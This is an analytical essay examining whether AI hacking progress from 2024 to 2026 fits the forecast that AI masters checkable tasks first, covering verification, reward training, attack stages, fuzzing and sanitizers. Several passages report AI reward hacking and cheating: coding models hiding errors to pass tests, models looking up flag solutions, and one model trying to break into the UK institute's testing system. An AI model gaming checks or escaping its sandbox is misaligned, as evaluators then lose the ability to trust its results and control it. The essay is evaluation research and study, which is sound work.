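# AI hacking ability from 2024 to 2026 as a test of the forecast that AI masters checkable tasks first

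## The forecast that AI learns checkable tasks first

Hacking a computer system means finding flaws in its software and using them to make it do things its owner never intended. For decades people did this work with help from automatic tools. Since 2024 large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have done a growing share of it. Some researchers think this is because a computer can often check within seconds whether an attack succeeded, and AI seems to learn fastest on tasks where a computer can check its attempts.

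In a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gave the name "verifier's law" to the expectation that AI learns checkable tasks first. A task's checkability, or verifiability, is how easily, quickly and reliably a person or, ideally, a program can judge whether an attempt succeeded. If Wei is right, hacking should be among the skills that AI masters early, starting with its most checkable parts.

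### Hard to find, easy to check

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check, since checking just means looking for repeated digits. Wei calls this gap asymmetry of verification. Some tasks lack it, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as long as computing it. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in one sentence, but testing it takes years.

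*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested how well language models solved problems and how well they judged answers. On Sudoku, 3SAT (a logic problem) and some sets of maths problems, the models were unusually good at judging answers relative to their ability to solve the problems. Judging has no such advantage in matrix multiplication.

In software security, finding a flaw is much harder than confirming it. A researcher may read code for weeks before finding a place where a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Once she has an input that triggers the flaw, anyone can run the program on it and see the crash. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, praised a set of tests because "either a crash occurs, or it doesn't".

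People can also widen the gap by preparing a check in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths contest and a good set of tests for a coding problem. The security equivalent is a sanitizer, which is code built into a program that stops it and reports the error when a certain kind of error occurs. When Glazunov and Brand added one to their test programs, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on memory-corruption tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.32 with a single attempt per task. The sanitizer caught memory errors that do not reliably cause a crash, so a higher score that comes with a better check may not mean the model has improved.

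All this favours the attacker's side of the work. The blogger hsaghir (2026) distinguishes whether someone has found a bug, which running the attack settles, from whether a system is safe. No single run can prove that a program has no flaws, although one crash is enough to prove that it has one.

### Verifier's law

Wei writes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Keles (2025) had already argued in March of that year, in *Verifiability is the Limit*, that people's ability to verify limits what they can build with language models.

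Wei's version is more useful for a test because he says what makes a task verifiable. He names five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a computer can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions from worse to better.

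A crash under a sanitizer is an objective result that can be checked quickly and at scale, with fairly little noise. It ranks attempts poorly, because neither an input that almost reaches the flaw nor one that comes nowhere near it causes a crash. Wei thinks this matters less than it might seem, since a trainer can average yes-or-no results over many examples. For solvable problems with all five properties, he makes the bolder forecast that AI will solve them "in the next few years".

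### How a check trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model using automatic checks of its answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open project for training language models, gave the method its name. The method needs an oracle, a program that tests whether an attempt succeeded. The model answers a task, and the answer earns a fixed reward if the oracle finds it correct (10 points in *Tulu 3*) and nothing if it is wrong. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely, and the process repeats. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because a model that drifts too far while increasing its reward tends to get worse at everything else.

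The first results were modest. In the smaller of two *Tulu 3* models, this stage raised accuracy on school maths problems from 84.3% to 87.6% and on competition maths from 42.0% to 43.7%. The average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. This is roughly what one would expect if the gains go mainly to tasks whose answers can be checked.

By 2026 the method ran at a much larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training in batches of 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, about 25,000 attempts in all. Cybersecurity made up 4% of the training tasks and coding 68%. The basic calculation compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, and the model shifts towards what the successful attempts did. If all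 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

This is why the missing fifth property, partial credit, could hinder learning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls reliable partial credit the main open gap in the method. A November 2025 sequel by Keles gives the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but a wrong answer gives no hint of how wrong it is, so Keles doubts that practice alone would teach a model to factor. He proposes "verifiable progress" as the real limit. If he is right, the example contradicts the one-line version of verifier's law. It is weaker evidence against the five-property version, because factoring lacks the fifth property.

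### How a check helps without training

An oracle can also raise success rates without any learning. In generate-and-check, a model makes many attempts at a task and the oracle picks out any that worked. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, twenty of them give a 64% chance of at least one success. Without a check, nobody would know which of the twenty to keep.

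Glazunov and Brand showed that giving a model more attempts can greatly raise its score without further training. On tasks that involved overflowing a block of memory, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.40 with one attempt and 0.96 with ten.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) carefully examined the question for hacking two months before verifier's law was published. (The first author is Boyi Wei of Princeton, not Jason Wei.) The paper distinguishes computing used during an attack from computing used beforehand to improve the attacker's model and tools. It argues that both help in hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether it has gotten in or extracted the hidden data. With eight hours on a high-end AI chip and no outside help, the researchers improved a model's success on hacking puzzles for high-school students by more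 than 40% over its baseline.

An attacker can't always reset a target after a failed attempt. They can try a thousand inputs on a private copy of a program, but a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Jason Wei's five properties don't include the ability to reset. Karpathy's *Verifiability*, a similar argument from later in 2025, lists it first among the conditions for an AI to practise a task.

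A check can be used to train a model or to search for an answer at the time of use, and the two are easily confused. Jason Wei's law is about training, but his leading example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for the best answer to a single problem by guessing and checking. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* separates the two uses and notes that a check available in training may not be available at the time of use. Maths contests, for example, have answer keys only for old problems. A crash is unusual because it can serve as a check in both cases. Hacking scores can therefore rise through training or through search, and only gains from training bear directly on the law.

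### Four predictions

Applied to hacking, verifier's law has four consequences that evidence could contradict.

1. Well-checked hacking tasks improve faster than poorly checked work of similar difficulty.
2. Within an attack, AI masters the better-checked stages earlier.
3. Where the check is only partial, AI produces output that passes the check without being right.
4. A better check brings faster gains.

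Equal progress on well-checked hacking and on poorly checked work of similar difficulty, such as writing legal strategy, would count against prediction 1. So would large differences in progress between equally checkable tasks, because something other than the check would then be setting the pace. But poorly checked work to compare with is hard to find. Wei observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that benchmarks without them would struggle to catch on. He takes AI's success on these benchmarks as support for the law. This support is weaker than it looks, since tasks that are hard to score produce few scores, whether or not AI is improving at them.

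Prediction 2 partly avoids this problem by comparing parts of the same job, attempted by the same models in the same months. It fails if AI masters a poorly checked stage, such as judging which machine in a network is worth attacking, as early as a well-checked one. The stages also differ in difficulty, so it would take several such cases to count strongly against the prediction.

There was a small warning for prediction 3 as early as 2024. Some of the test programs that Glazunov and Brand used contained an accidental shortcut, because almost any unexpected character made them crash and the check counted these crashes as successes. Removing the shortcut lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts from 0.76 to 0.55. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in three benchmarks for AI that operates a computer. Their built-in checkers passed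 more than 20% of the attempts that a more careful automatic checker judged to be failures.

Training can make exploiting such leaks a habit. *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* (2026) explains that random errors in a check slow learning by making each attempt less informative. Consistent errors are worse, because the model can learn to exploit them, and then its reward rises while its work deteriorates. In *MiMo-V2.6*, coding models trained on test results alone increasingly hid errors and loosened input checks to get their code through. Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, describes a related problem in security, where a reward for crashes alone doesn't measure distinct discoveries or deeper skill. It would count against prediction 3 if inspection showed that output from partly checked tasks was right as often as output from fully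 checked ones. Confirming the prediction would give the law only limited support, since anyone who has watched people work to a target would predict the same.

Prediction 4 comes closest to an experiment, because it can be tested by changing only the check and seeing whether learning speeds up. *MiMo-V2.6* reports a similar comparison for coding. With a grader that ranked the passing solutions by quality, the pass rate kept improving through 52 training steps. Without it, attempts grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the gains were hard to sustain. This result fits the prediction, but the grader may have helped mainly by keeping attempts short. If a better check left the pace of learning unchanged, that would count against the prediction. An immediate jump in scores when the check changes, like the one the sanitizer produced, would not be evidence for or against it.

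### Dates and units

Wei wrote in July 2025, having seen years of AI results, so only later evidence can test the law. For hacking, one could move the cutoff back two months to May, when Wei and colleagues argued that the field's strong checks would let AI attackers improve themselves.

A defender of the law can also excuse any failure by saying that the task was not "possible to solve", as the law requires, or that the few years it allows are not up. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) made this complaint about an older forecast that new abilities appear as computing power grows. It argued that nobody could refute that forecast because it did not specify which abilities would appear or when. Verifier's law is more specific about which abilities but vague about when, although Wei has occasionally given dates elsewhere. According to *AI in 2025*, an account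 of one of his talks, he guessed that AI could automate AI research by 2027.

Taken literally, the word "proportional" in Wei's law means that a task twice as verifiable is twice as easy to train. Wei gives no unit for either quantity, so the law can't be used to calculate how fast hacking should improve, or to judge whether it improved too fast or too slowly. The law can only predict the order in which AI learns tasks, with more checkable tasks first. Even that prediction is clear only when one task is at least as good as another on all five properties. If one task's check is faster and the other's is less noisy, the law doesn't determine which task AI should learn first.

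*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses language models to rate how well AI could learn 17,951 work tasks from the US economy by reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a body scored zero, and the rest were scored from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, one of which is the method of checking. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have yet to compare the ratings with what AI went on to automate. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation across the eight dimensions, which makes the forecast harder to test. Tasks that are easy to check also tend to be easy to simulate and quick to give feedback, so fast improvement on a task may be due to any of these, or to other causes such as investment.

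A task's checkability can change even when the task stays the same. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, from GPT-3 onwards, on reproducing one AI experiment and scored the attempts against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed on a pass-or-fail basis, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable in 2023. Rating tasks after seeing the results therefore risks labelling as "checkable" whatever AI has already learned to do. A fair test has to rate the check by its own features, such as its speed and error rate, before looking at the scores.

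## Which stages of a cyberattack a computer can check

Testing prediction 2, that AI masters the better-checked stages of an attack earlier, requires a list of stages and a rating of how well each can be checked. Security teams already divide attacks into stages to help them choose where to interrupt an attack. A common division, from the arms company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages and runs from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives", such as stealing data. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, used this division to organise tests of AI models. The eight stages below follow a similar order but separate skills that need different checks.

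Most tests check the outcome of an attack rather than the method, as Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task, for example, has a secret string, the flag, stored where only a successful attack should reach it. The last five columns of the table rate each check on the properties that Wei lists. The ratings are judgements about how the check works in a laboratory, not about how well AI does at the stage.

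| Stage | What success means | Usual check | Objective | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | An accurate picture of the target and a good choice of where to attack | Answer key for a test network | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Finding a flaw | An input that triggers a real flaw | Sanitizer crash | yes | yes | yes | mostly | no |
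| Building an exploit | Control over the program | Flag that only the attacker's own code can read | yes | yes | yes | mostly | partly |
| Tricking a person | Someone gives up a password or opens a file | Clicks and logins in a trial | yes | no | no | no | partly |
| Gaining higher privileges | Administrator rights | Secret in a file that only the administrator can read | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
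| Moving through a network | Control of more machines | Number of machines or flags captured | yes | yes | partly | mostly | yes |
| Staying hidden | Nobody notices, or nobody can tell who did it | Alerts from detection software, or AI judges | partly | no | partly | no | partly |
| Stealing or damaging data | Data leaves, changes or disappears | File arrives at a set address, or a service stops | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly |

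### From reconnaissance to stolen data

Reconnaissance involves gathering facts about a target and telling promising leads from dead ends. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a list of hacking skills from a company that tests AI models, covers both. The facts include which staff, machines and security products the target has. Whoever builds a test network knows what is in it, so a program can compare a model's list of machines with the real one. Scoring the model's judgement about leads is harder, because a good lead can fail for other reasons and nobody sees how the leads that weren't followed would have turned out.

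A sanitizer crash is strong evidence that an AI has found a flaw, but sanitizers catch only certain kinds of error. CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, therefore covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. A website can have a serious flaw, such as showing one customer another customer's orders, without crashing, so test builders check for an effect of the attack instead. CVE-Bench, a set of 40 known flaws in web applications, accepts any of eight effects, including a new file in a specified location, a login as administrator and a site that stops responding.

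An exploit turns a flaw into something an attacker can use, so the check has to show that the attacker can control the target. Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also works for the security company Bugcrowd, gives the example of making the target launch a calculator, which an outsider should never be able to do. Reading a flag that the attacker can reach only by running their own code also shows control. Some 2026 tests also give credit for steps toward full control.

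A program is much less useful for checking whether an AI can trick a person. Whether someone typed a password into a fake page is clear-cut, but finding out takes a real person and perhaps days of waiting, and a message that fools one reader may not fool the next. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists simulated phishing (deceptive messages sent as a test) as one way to measure the skill, and also describes controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI help. CVE-Bench includes simulated victims for attacks that need one, but these are scripts that open a page automatically, so they test only the attack code and not whether the attack would persuade a person.

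Gaining higher privileges has the cleanest check. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) gave a model an ordinary user account on a Linux machine and asked it to become root, the administrator with full control. A program confirmed success by looking for a random secret from a file belonging to root, which changed with each run. Any route to root counts, so the model can't get credit for the wrong flaw.

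Normann and colleagues also used this check as a training reward. On twelve test machines with ten runs each, a small open model succeeded in 40.8% of runs at first. Training it to imitate another model's successful attempts raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning with the check raised it to 93.3%. The remaining failures all involved one kind of weakness that the training had left out. Training with a good check can clearly teach a model this stage, but it may not be the only way to learn it, since Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run without the study's training.

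Researchers test movement through a network on a cyber range, a simulated network with flags or valuable files on several machines. They count how many of the flags or files the attacker reaches. Yan describes a set of 40 such networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. The count gives partial credit, unlike a test that checks only for a crash or a single flag. But each attempt needs its own network, so running thousands at once is expensive.

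Staying hidden is hard to check because success means that something didn't happen. Irregular counts avoiding detection during the attack, leaving little evidence for investigators and obscuring who was responsible as parts of this. A laboratory can install detection software and count the alerts, but a lack of alerts shows only that this software missed the attack. Many tests don't even count alerts. The simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used in April 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

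*StealthBench* (2026) had panels of language models use a written scoring guide to judge records of attacks. The guide made the verdicts consistent enough to use. Some of the successful attacks in every model family were reckless. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and *StealthBench* did not compare them with what real detection tools catch.

At the last stage, a program can check that a file arrived at a set address or that a database changed. It can rarely check whether the data was worth stealing, so test builders decide in advance which files count as valuable. Money is an exception because a program can measure the thief's gain directly. In SCONE-Bench, models attack copies of smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency, and succeed if their own balance grows by at least 0.1 Ether or BNB.

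### Laboratory copies, live targets and outcomes without a check

A private copy of the target meets the three conditions for practice that Willison (2025) quotes from Karpathy. An attacker can reset it, attack it many times, and reward success automatically. Normann and colleagues, for instance, started every run on a fresh copy of the machine.

A live target also provides feedback, since a command runs or fails and a stolen password works or doesn't. But defenders may notice the attempt and lock the attacker out, repair the flaw or quietly watch. A crash that would be harmless in a laboratory could take down the service the attacker hoped to use. Live feedback can guide an attack under way, but live targets are poor for practice because each failure may end the attack.

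Laboratory tests are a weaker guide to real attacks when the task is tricking people or staying hidden than when it is finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker with a copy of the software can find a flaw and perfect an exploit before touching the real system, but can't copy the employee who will read the phishing message or the team that watches the network.

Some outcomes have no good check in either setting. An intruder who meets no resistance for a month may have escaped notice, or the defenders may be studying the intruder. The value of stolen documents depends on what a buyer or a government does with them, which can take years to become clear. A developer could have a language model score either outcome and use the score as a reward, but training would then also reinforce behavior that the model mistakenly scored highly.

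### How checks mislead

Even a quick, definite check, such as whether a program crashes, can reward the wrong result. Many crashes only stop a program and give an attacker no control over it. Others come from a different flaw than the one under test. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi describes training its models to trigger a specified flaw, using cases from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. Complex C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the hard part is causing the right crash.

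CyberGym accepts an input only if it crashes the old version of a program and not the repaired one. If the repair was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and the check rejects it. The check can also accept a wrong input if an unrelated change between the versions prevents some other crash. Language models were no better as judges, because they gave different verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi settled on comparing the type of error and the location of the crash with those in the original sanitizer report, which takes little compute and always gives the same answer.

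This fix makes the task narrower. Xiaomi's instructions tell the model the function where the crash must occur. Brumley warns that hints like this remove much of the search, since the model may be able to read the whole function at once, while someone hunting for an unknown flaw has to search the entire program. A model trained this way gets more practice at triggering flaws than at finding them.

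If a model earns the same reward for every crash, it can keep returning to the easiest flaw and never learn to look for others. Brumley would instead ask the model to find all the flaws in a program and provide a proof of vulnerability for each, meaning an input that triggers the flaw. His grader runs these inputs and groups the crashes by backtrace, the list of functions that were running when the program failed.

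Suppose a model submits four inputs: two trigger the same flaw, one triggers another and one does nothing. A plain crash reward counts three successes, while Brumley's grader counts two discoveries and penalizes the model for the input that did nothing. Backtraces don't reliably show whether two crashes share a flaw, since a single flaw can crash a program in several places, so someone still has to decide what counts as the same flaw.

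The grader also has to accept correct answers that its designers didn't expect. Brumley reports that half of the hand-built programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automatic hacking systems, contained unplanned flaws, although he says the contest cost $60 million to design. He therefore adds each confirmed new flaw to the answer key. The grader still measures only discovery. To teach control, Brumley wants a separate check that requires evidence of it, such as the launched calculator.

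Flags have a different weakness. They are very hard to guess, but they can leak. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that all the models in its review sometimes tried guessing, and none ever succeeded. But OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 solved a few tasks by looking up published solutions to old puzzles, and some agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Using a new random secret for each run, as Normann and colleagues did, prevents models from getting flags from published solutions.

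An attack can also pass a check for its effect without using the intended method. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. It overwhelmed the server with random data instead, and the check counted this as a success.

Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tasks to attempt a shortcut. The share of runs with such an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one case, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. AISI reads the records of its tests by hand and knows of no successful shortcut in its published results. Scores from tests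 without this kind of review deserve less trust.

### The predicted order

Differences in difficulty between tasks can hide the effect of having an automatic check. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 CTF tasks to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It succeeded at 40% of the tasks on staying hidden, 11% of those on reconnaissance and 6% of those on exploiting flaws. All the tasks used flags, including those on staying hidden, so the comparison mostly shows which tasks were harder for that model, even though the order looks close to the reverse of what verifier's law predicts. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the tasks on staying hidden may have needed fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

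A fairer test would follow each stage separately over several generations of models. Whole attacks are weaker evidence about order, because a late stage can't succeed until the earlier ones have. Since Wei plays down the need for partial credit, the predicted order rests on his other four properties:

1. Gaining higher privileges
2. Finding memory flaws and building exploits
3. Moving through a network, and copying or damaging data
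4. Reconnaissance
5. Tricking people and staying hidden

The top three groups are close together, and a better-designed test could change their order. There is a much stronger case for predicting that AI will master all three before it gets good at choosing targets, deceiving people or avoiding notice. The least certain part of the ranking is placing deception below reconnaissance. Checks on deception are slower and noisier, but people can more easily agree on whether someone gave up a password than on whether an attacker chose the best lead.

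## Before 2024: automatic bug finding with fuzzers and sanitizers

Security teams used crashes to confirm memory flaws long before language models could hack. They found these crashes with fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and record the ones that make it fail. A classic fuzzer tries inputs and checks the results but does no training, so its history shows how much a good check can achieve without a capable model.

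### The fuzzing loop

The simplest fuzzers make random inputs and watch only for crashes. Coverage-guided fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches. The best-known is AFL, along with its successor AFL++. Someone supplies a few sample files, such as ordinary photos for an image viewer, and the fuzzer then repeats five steps, which *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) sets out in pseudocode:

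1. Choose one of the saved inputs.
2. Decide how many variants of it to try.
3. Make each variant by changing the input slightly at random.
4. Run the program on the variant.
5. If the program crashes, record the variant as a find. If the variant reaches new code, add it to the saved inputs. Otherwise throw it away.

"New code" usually means a new edge, which is a step from one block of instructions to another that no earlier input caused. Fuzzers mark these edges in a table during each run, as GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes.

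*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov chain*, by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, gives an example that shows how much the fifth step helps. A program crashes only if its input is the four characters "bad!". Each character is one byte, which can take 256 values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four bytes at random needs 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, tries on average.

Suppose the program compares one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A coverage-guided fuzzer might start from "xxxx" and change one randomly chosen byte to a random value. The chance of changing the first byte to "b" is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. When that happens, the program runs the second comparison for the first time, so the fuzzer saves "bxxx". Each of the four characters takes 1,024 tries on average, so finding all four takes 4,096. Böhme and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because a real fuzzer also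 spends time on older inputs. At 1,000 runs a second, blind guessing would take about 50 days and the guided search about four seconds.

Coverage gives the search some of the partial credit that a crash lacks, which is close to what Keles means by verifiable progress. But it rewards reaching any new code, even if no flaw is nearby. The partial credit also depends on how the program is written. If the program compares all four bytes in one step, getting three right produces the same coverage as getting none right, and the odds return to 1 in 4.3 billion. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016) described a way to rewrite such comparisons when the program is compiled, so that AFL can work out the value by itself.

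### What sanitizers catch and miss

AddressSanitizer, which Google engineers described in 2012, exposes most memory errors, including those that wouldn't crash the program on their own. For every eight bytes of the program's memory, it keeps one extra byte that records which of the eight the program may use. It also puts forbidden zones around each block of data. Before every read or write, code that the tool adds checks this record and stops the program if the access is forbidden. When the program frees a block, the tool marks it as forbidden and delays its reuse for a while.

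AddressSanitizer catches reads and writes beyond the end of a block of memory, as well as uses of memory that the program has already given up. In *AddressSanitizer*, Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues reported an average slowdown of 73% and over 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is built. According to LLVM's current manual for the tool, also titled *AddressSanitizer*, programs typically take twice as long to run. That is a small slowdown for a check that gives almost no false alarms, although the manual warns that its check for overflows in certain data containers is prone to them.

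The tool misses some errors because of its design. If a program has a block of 100 bytes and writes to position 105, the write lands in the forbidden zone and the tool reports it. But a write to position 500 may jump over the zone into another valid block, and the tool won't report it. It can also miss a use of freed memory if the program has since handled so much other data that the old block is back in use.

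A second tool, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, looks for operations that the rules of C and C++ leave undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest number a signed integer can hold, dividing by zero, or following a null pointer (an address that points nowhere). According to LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, most of the tool's checks print a report and let the program continue unless the tester sets them to stop it.

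A sanitizer can detect when a program breaks a rule of the language, but it can't tell whether behavior the rules allow is what the programmer intended. For example, when an unsigned integer, which can't be negative, grows too large, it wraps around to zero. The language allows this, and some code relies on it, but programmers often don't intend it. LLVM therefore leaves the check for it out of the standard set and provides ways to suppress it where it reports too many harmless cases.

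### OSS-Fuzz and the Cyber Grand Challenge

In December 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs fuzzers and sanitizers on open-source projects at very large scale. Five months later, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported that the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 possible security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's project page. Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) puts the service's false-positive rate near zero.

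DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to automate more of the job. In August 2016 it held the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, the first hacking tournament in which only machines took part. More than 100 groups had registered, according to USENIX, an association of computing researchers, and DARPA had narrowed the field to seven. Each team's system had to find flaws in programs that nobody had analysed before, patch its own copies and attack its opponents' copies.

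*Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) describes how the contestants' systems combined the random changes of fuzzing with symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like x in an equation, and solves for the value that would send the program down a chosen path. It can work out "bad!" directly from the comparisons.

Mayhem, from ForAllSecure, the team that Brumley led, won the $2 million prize and an invitation to play against some of the world's best human hackers at the DEF CON conference. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, had said that any finish except last place would be shocking (DARPA, 2016), and Mayhem came last.

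The contest showed that a machine could take an unknown program and produce a working attack and a patch by itself. But the teams' systems worked on custom programs for an operating system called DECREE, not on real software (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which allowed language models, used real open-source projects, which made it possible to measure how well fuzzing alone works on them.

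### Where fuzzing stalls

Structured files are hard to fuzz because most random changes make them invalid. Many formats begin with a fixed code, known as a magic number, and some include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file. If a fuzzer changes one byte of such a file, the checksum no longer matches, and the program may reject the file before reaching the flawed code. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) names magic numbers and checksums as two common obstacles. Symbolic execution can get past them, but it takes a lot of computing and often requires the source code or a precise description of the program's environment. A person can also remove the checksum test from the copy being fuzzed.

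A fuzzer can run faulty code many times without triggering the flaw. In an example from GitHub, a web server divides by zero only when one field of a request equals exactly 4,312. The fuzzer ran the faulty function 1,910 times without hitting that value. Every run covered the same edges, so coverage could not be used to distinguish a near miss such as 4,311 from a distant value such as 7.

Other flaws need inputs that are too large for a fuzzer or take too long to process. AFL limits inputs to 1 megabyte by default, but one flaw in the widely used library libxml2 needs more than 2 gigabytes. Fuzzers also tend to stop a run after 1 to 10 milliseconds. A flaw in Poppler, which displays PDF files, took 12 hours to trigger because a counter had to pass 4.3 billion before the program would use freed memory. An attacker would struggle to use a flaw that slow, but GitHub notes that most fuzzers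 also can't find flaws that take only a few seconds to trigger.

Much code never gets tested at all, because someone has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software. GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. Its two active harnesses reached about 19% of its code, compared with 93% for the compression library bzip2.

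Fuzzing can also cover one project well but miss flaws in the software around it. Poppler's harnesses reached about 60% of its code, but the PDF viewer Evince also relied on a library that the OSS-Fuzz setup left out, which handled an older document format called DjVu. The same GitHub researcher found a critical flaw in that library that let attackers take over a victim's computer when the victim opened a malicious file. Testers also often neglect encoders, the code that writes files, because the code that reads files is a more obvious target for attackers. GitHub cites this neglect to explain why people kept finding flaws in Exiv2, a library for image metadata, after more than three years of fuzzing.

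A fuzzer may also trigger a flaw in a program's logic without detecting it, because nothing crashes. Fuzzing can find some logic errors, such as an arithmetic mistake in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind many secure websites (Google, 2017). But a fuzzer can detect a wrong result only if someone has given it a way to check whether the result is right.

### Why an oracle was not enough

The failures on logic errors fit verifier's law well, since the check for them was poor. The division by zero and the misuse of freed memory in Poppler are harder to explain this way, because sanitizers can catch both kinds of error. The fuzzers missed these flaws because they never produced an input that triggered them.

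Running more tests is a poor substitute for choosing better inputs. At the 2017 rate of 10 trillion inputs a day, all of OSS-Fuzz would take about 37 seconds on average to find a specific four-byte value by random guessing, and about 5,000 years to find an eight-byte one. *Improving Grey-Box Fuzzing by Modeling Program Behavior* (Karamcheti, Mann and Rosenberg, 2018) notes that of the millions of inputs in a typical AFL run, only a handful cause a crash or new program behavior.

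Researchers trained a model to predict what a program would do with each input, then ran the inputs whose predicted outcomes were least certain. On programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, this method found more crashes and reached more code with far fewer runs. Each run was checked in the same way as before, so the gain came from choosing better inputs.

Language models later also improved the candidates by writing harnesses. SC Media describes this as one of the most time-consuming manual steps in fuzzing, and reports that Google's use of models raised coverage in 272 C and C++ projects. The new harnesses exposed 26 vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that was about 20 years old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. Models have also become much better at writing the inputs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in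 vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that they went from finding under 20% of the flaws on CyberGym at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

Even a tool that is good at proposing possible bugs still needs a way to check that they are real. Kilian and Ingram say that AI agents scanning code without a fuzzer often report flaws that aren't real, and that most large projects can't afford to have the best models scan their code continuously. They see fuzzing as a cheap source of confirmed bugs.

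None of this refutes Jason Wei's law, because ordinary fuzzers do no training. It does count against a looser version of the forecast, in which a fast and reliable check is enough for automation to master a task. It also suggests that the law leaves out a condition, since a model needs some successes to learn from. A model that guessed the four bytes of "bad!" at random would succeed about once in 170,000 training batches of the size that Xiaomi used. Until models could read code well enough to guess much better than that, a crash check would have given them almost no successes to learn from. Crash checks may therefore have become useful for training only after models had learned a good deal about code in some other way.

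## 2024 to 2026: capture-the-flag scores

Fuzzers had a good check but chose their inputs almost blindly, whereas language models can read code and make plans. Since 2023, researchers have measured the models' hacking ability mainly with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. People already competed to solve these puzzles in hundreds of contests a year, which supplied many tasks with an automatic check.

### How a flag works

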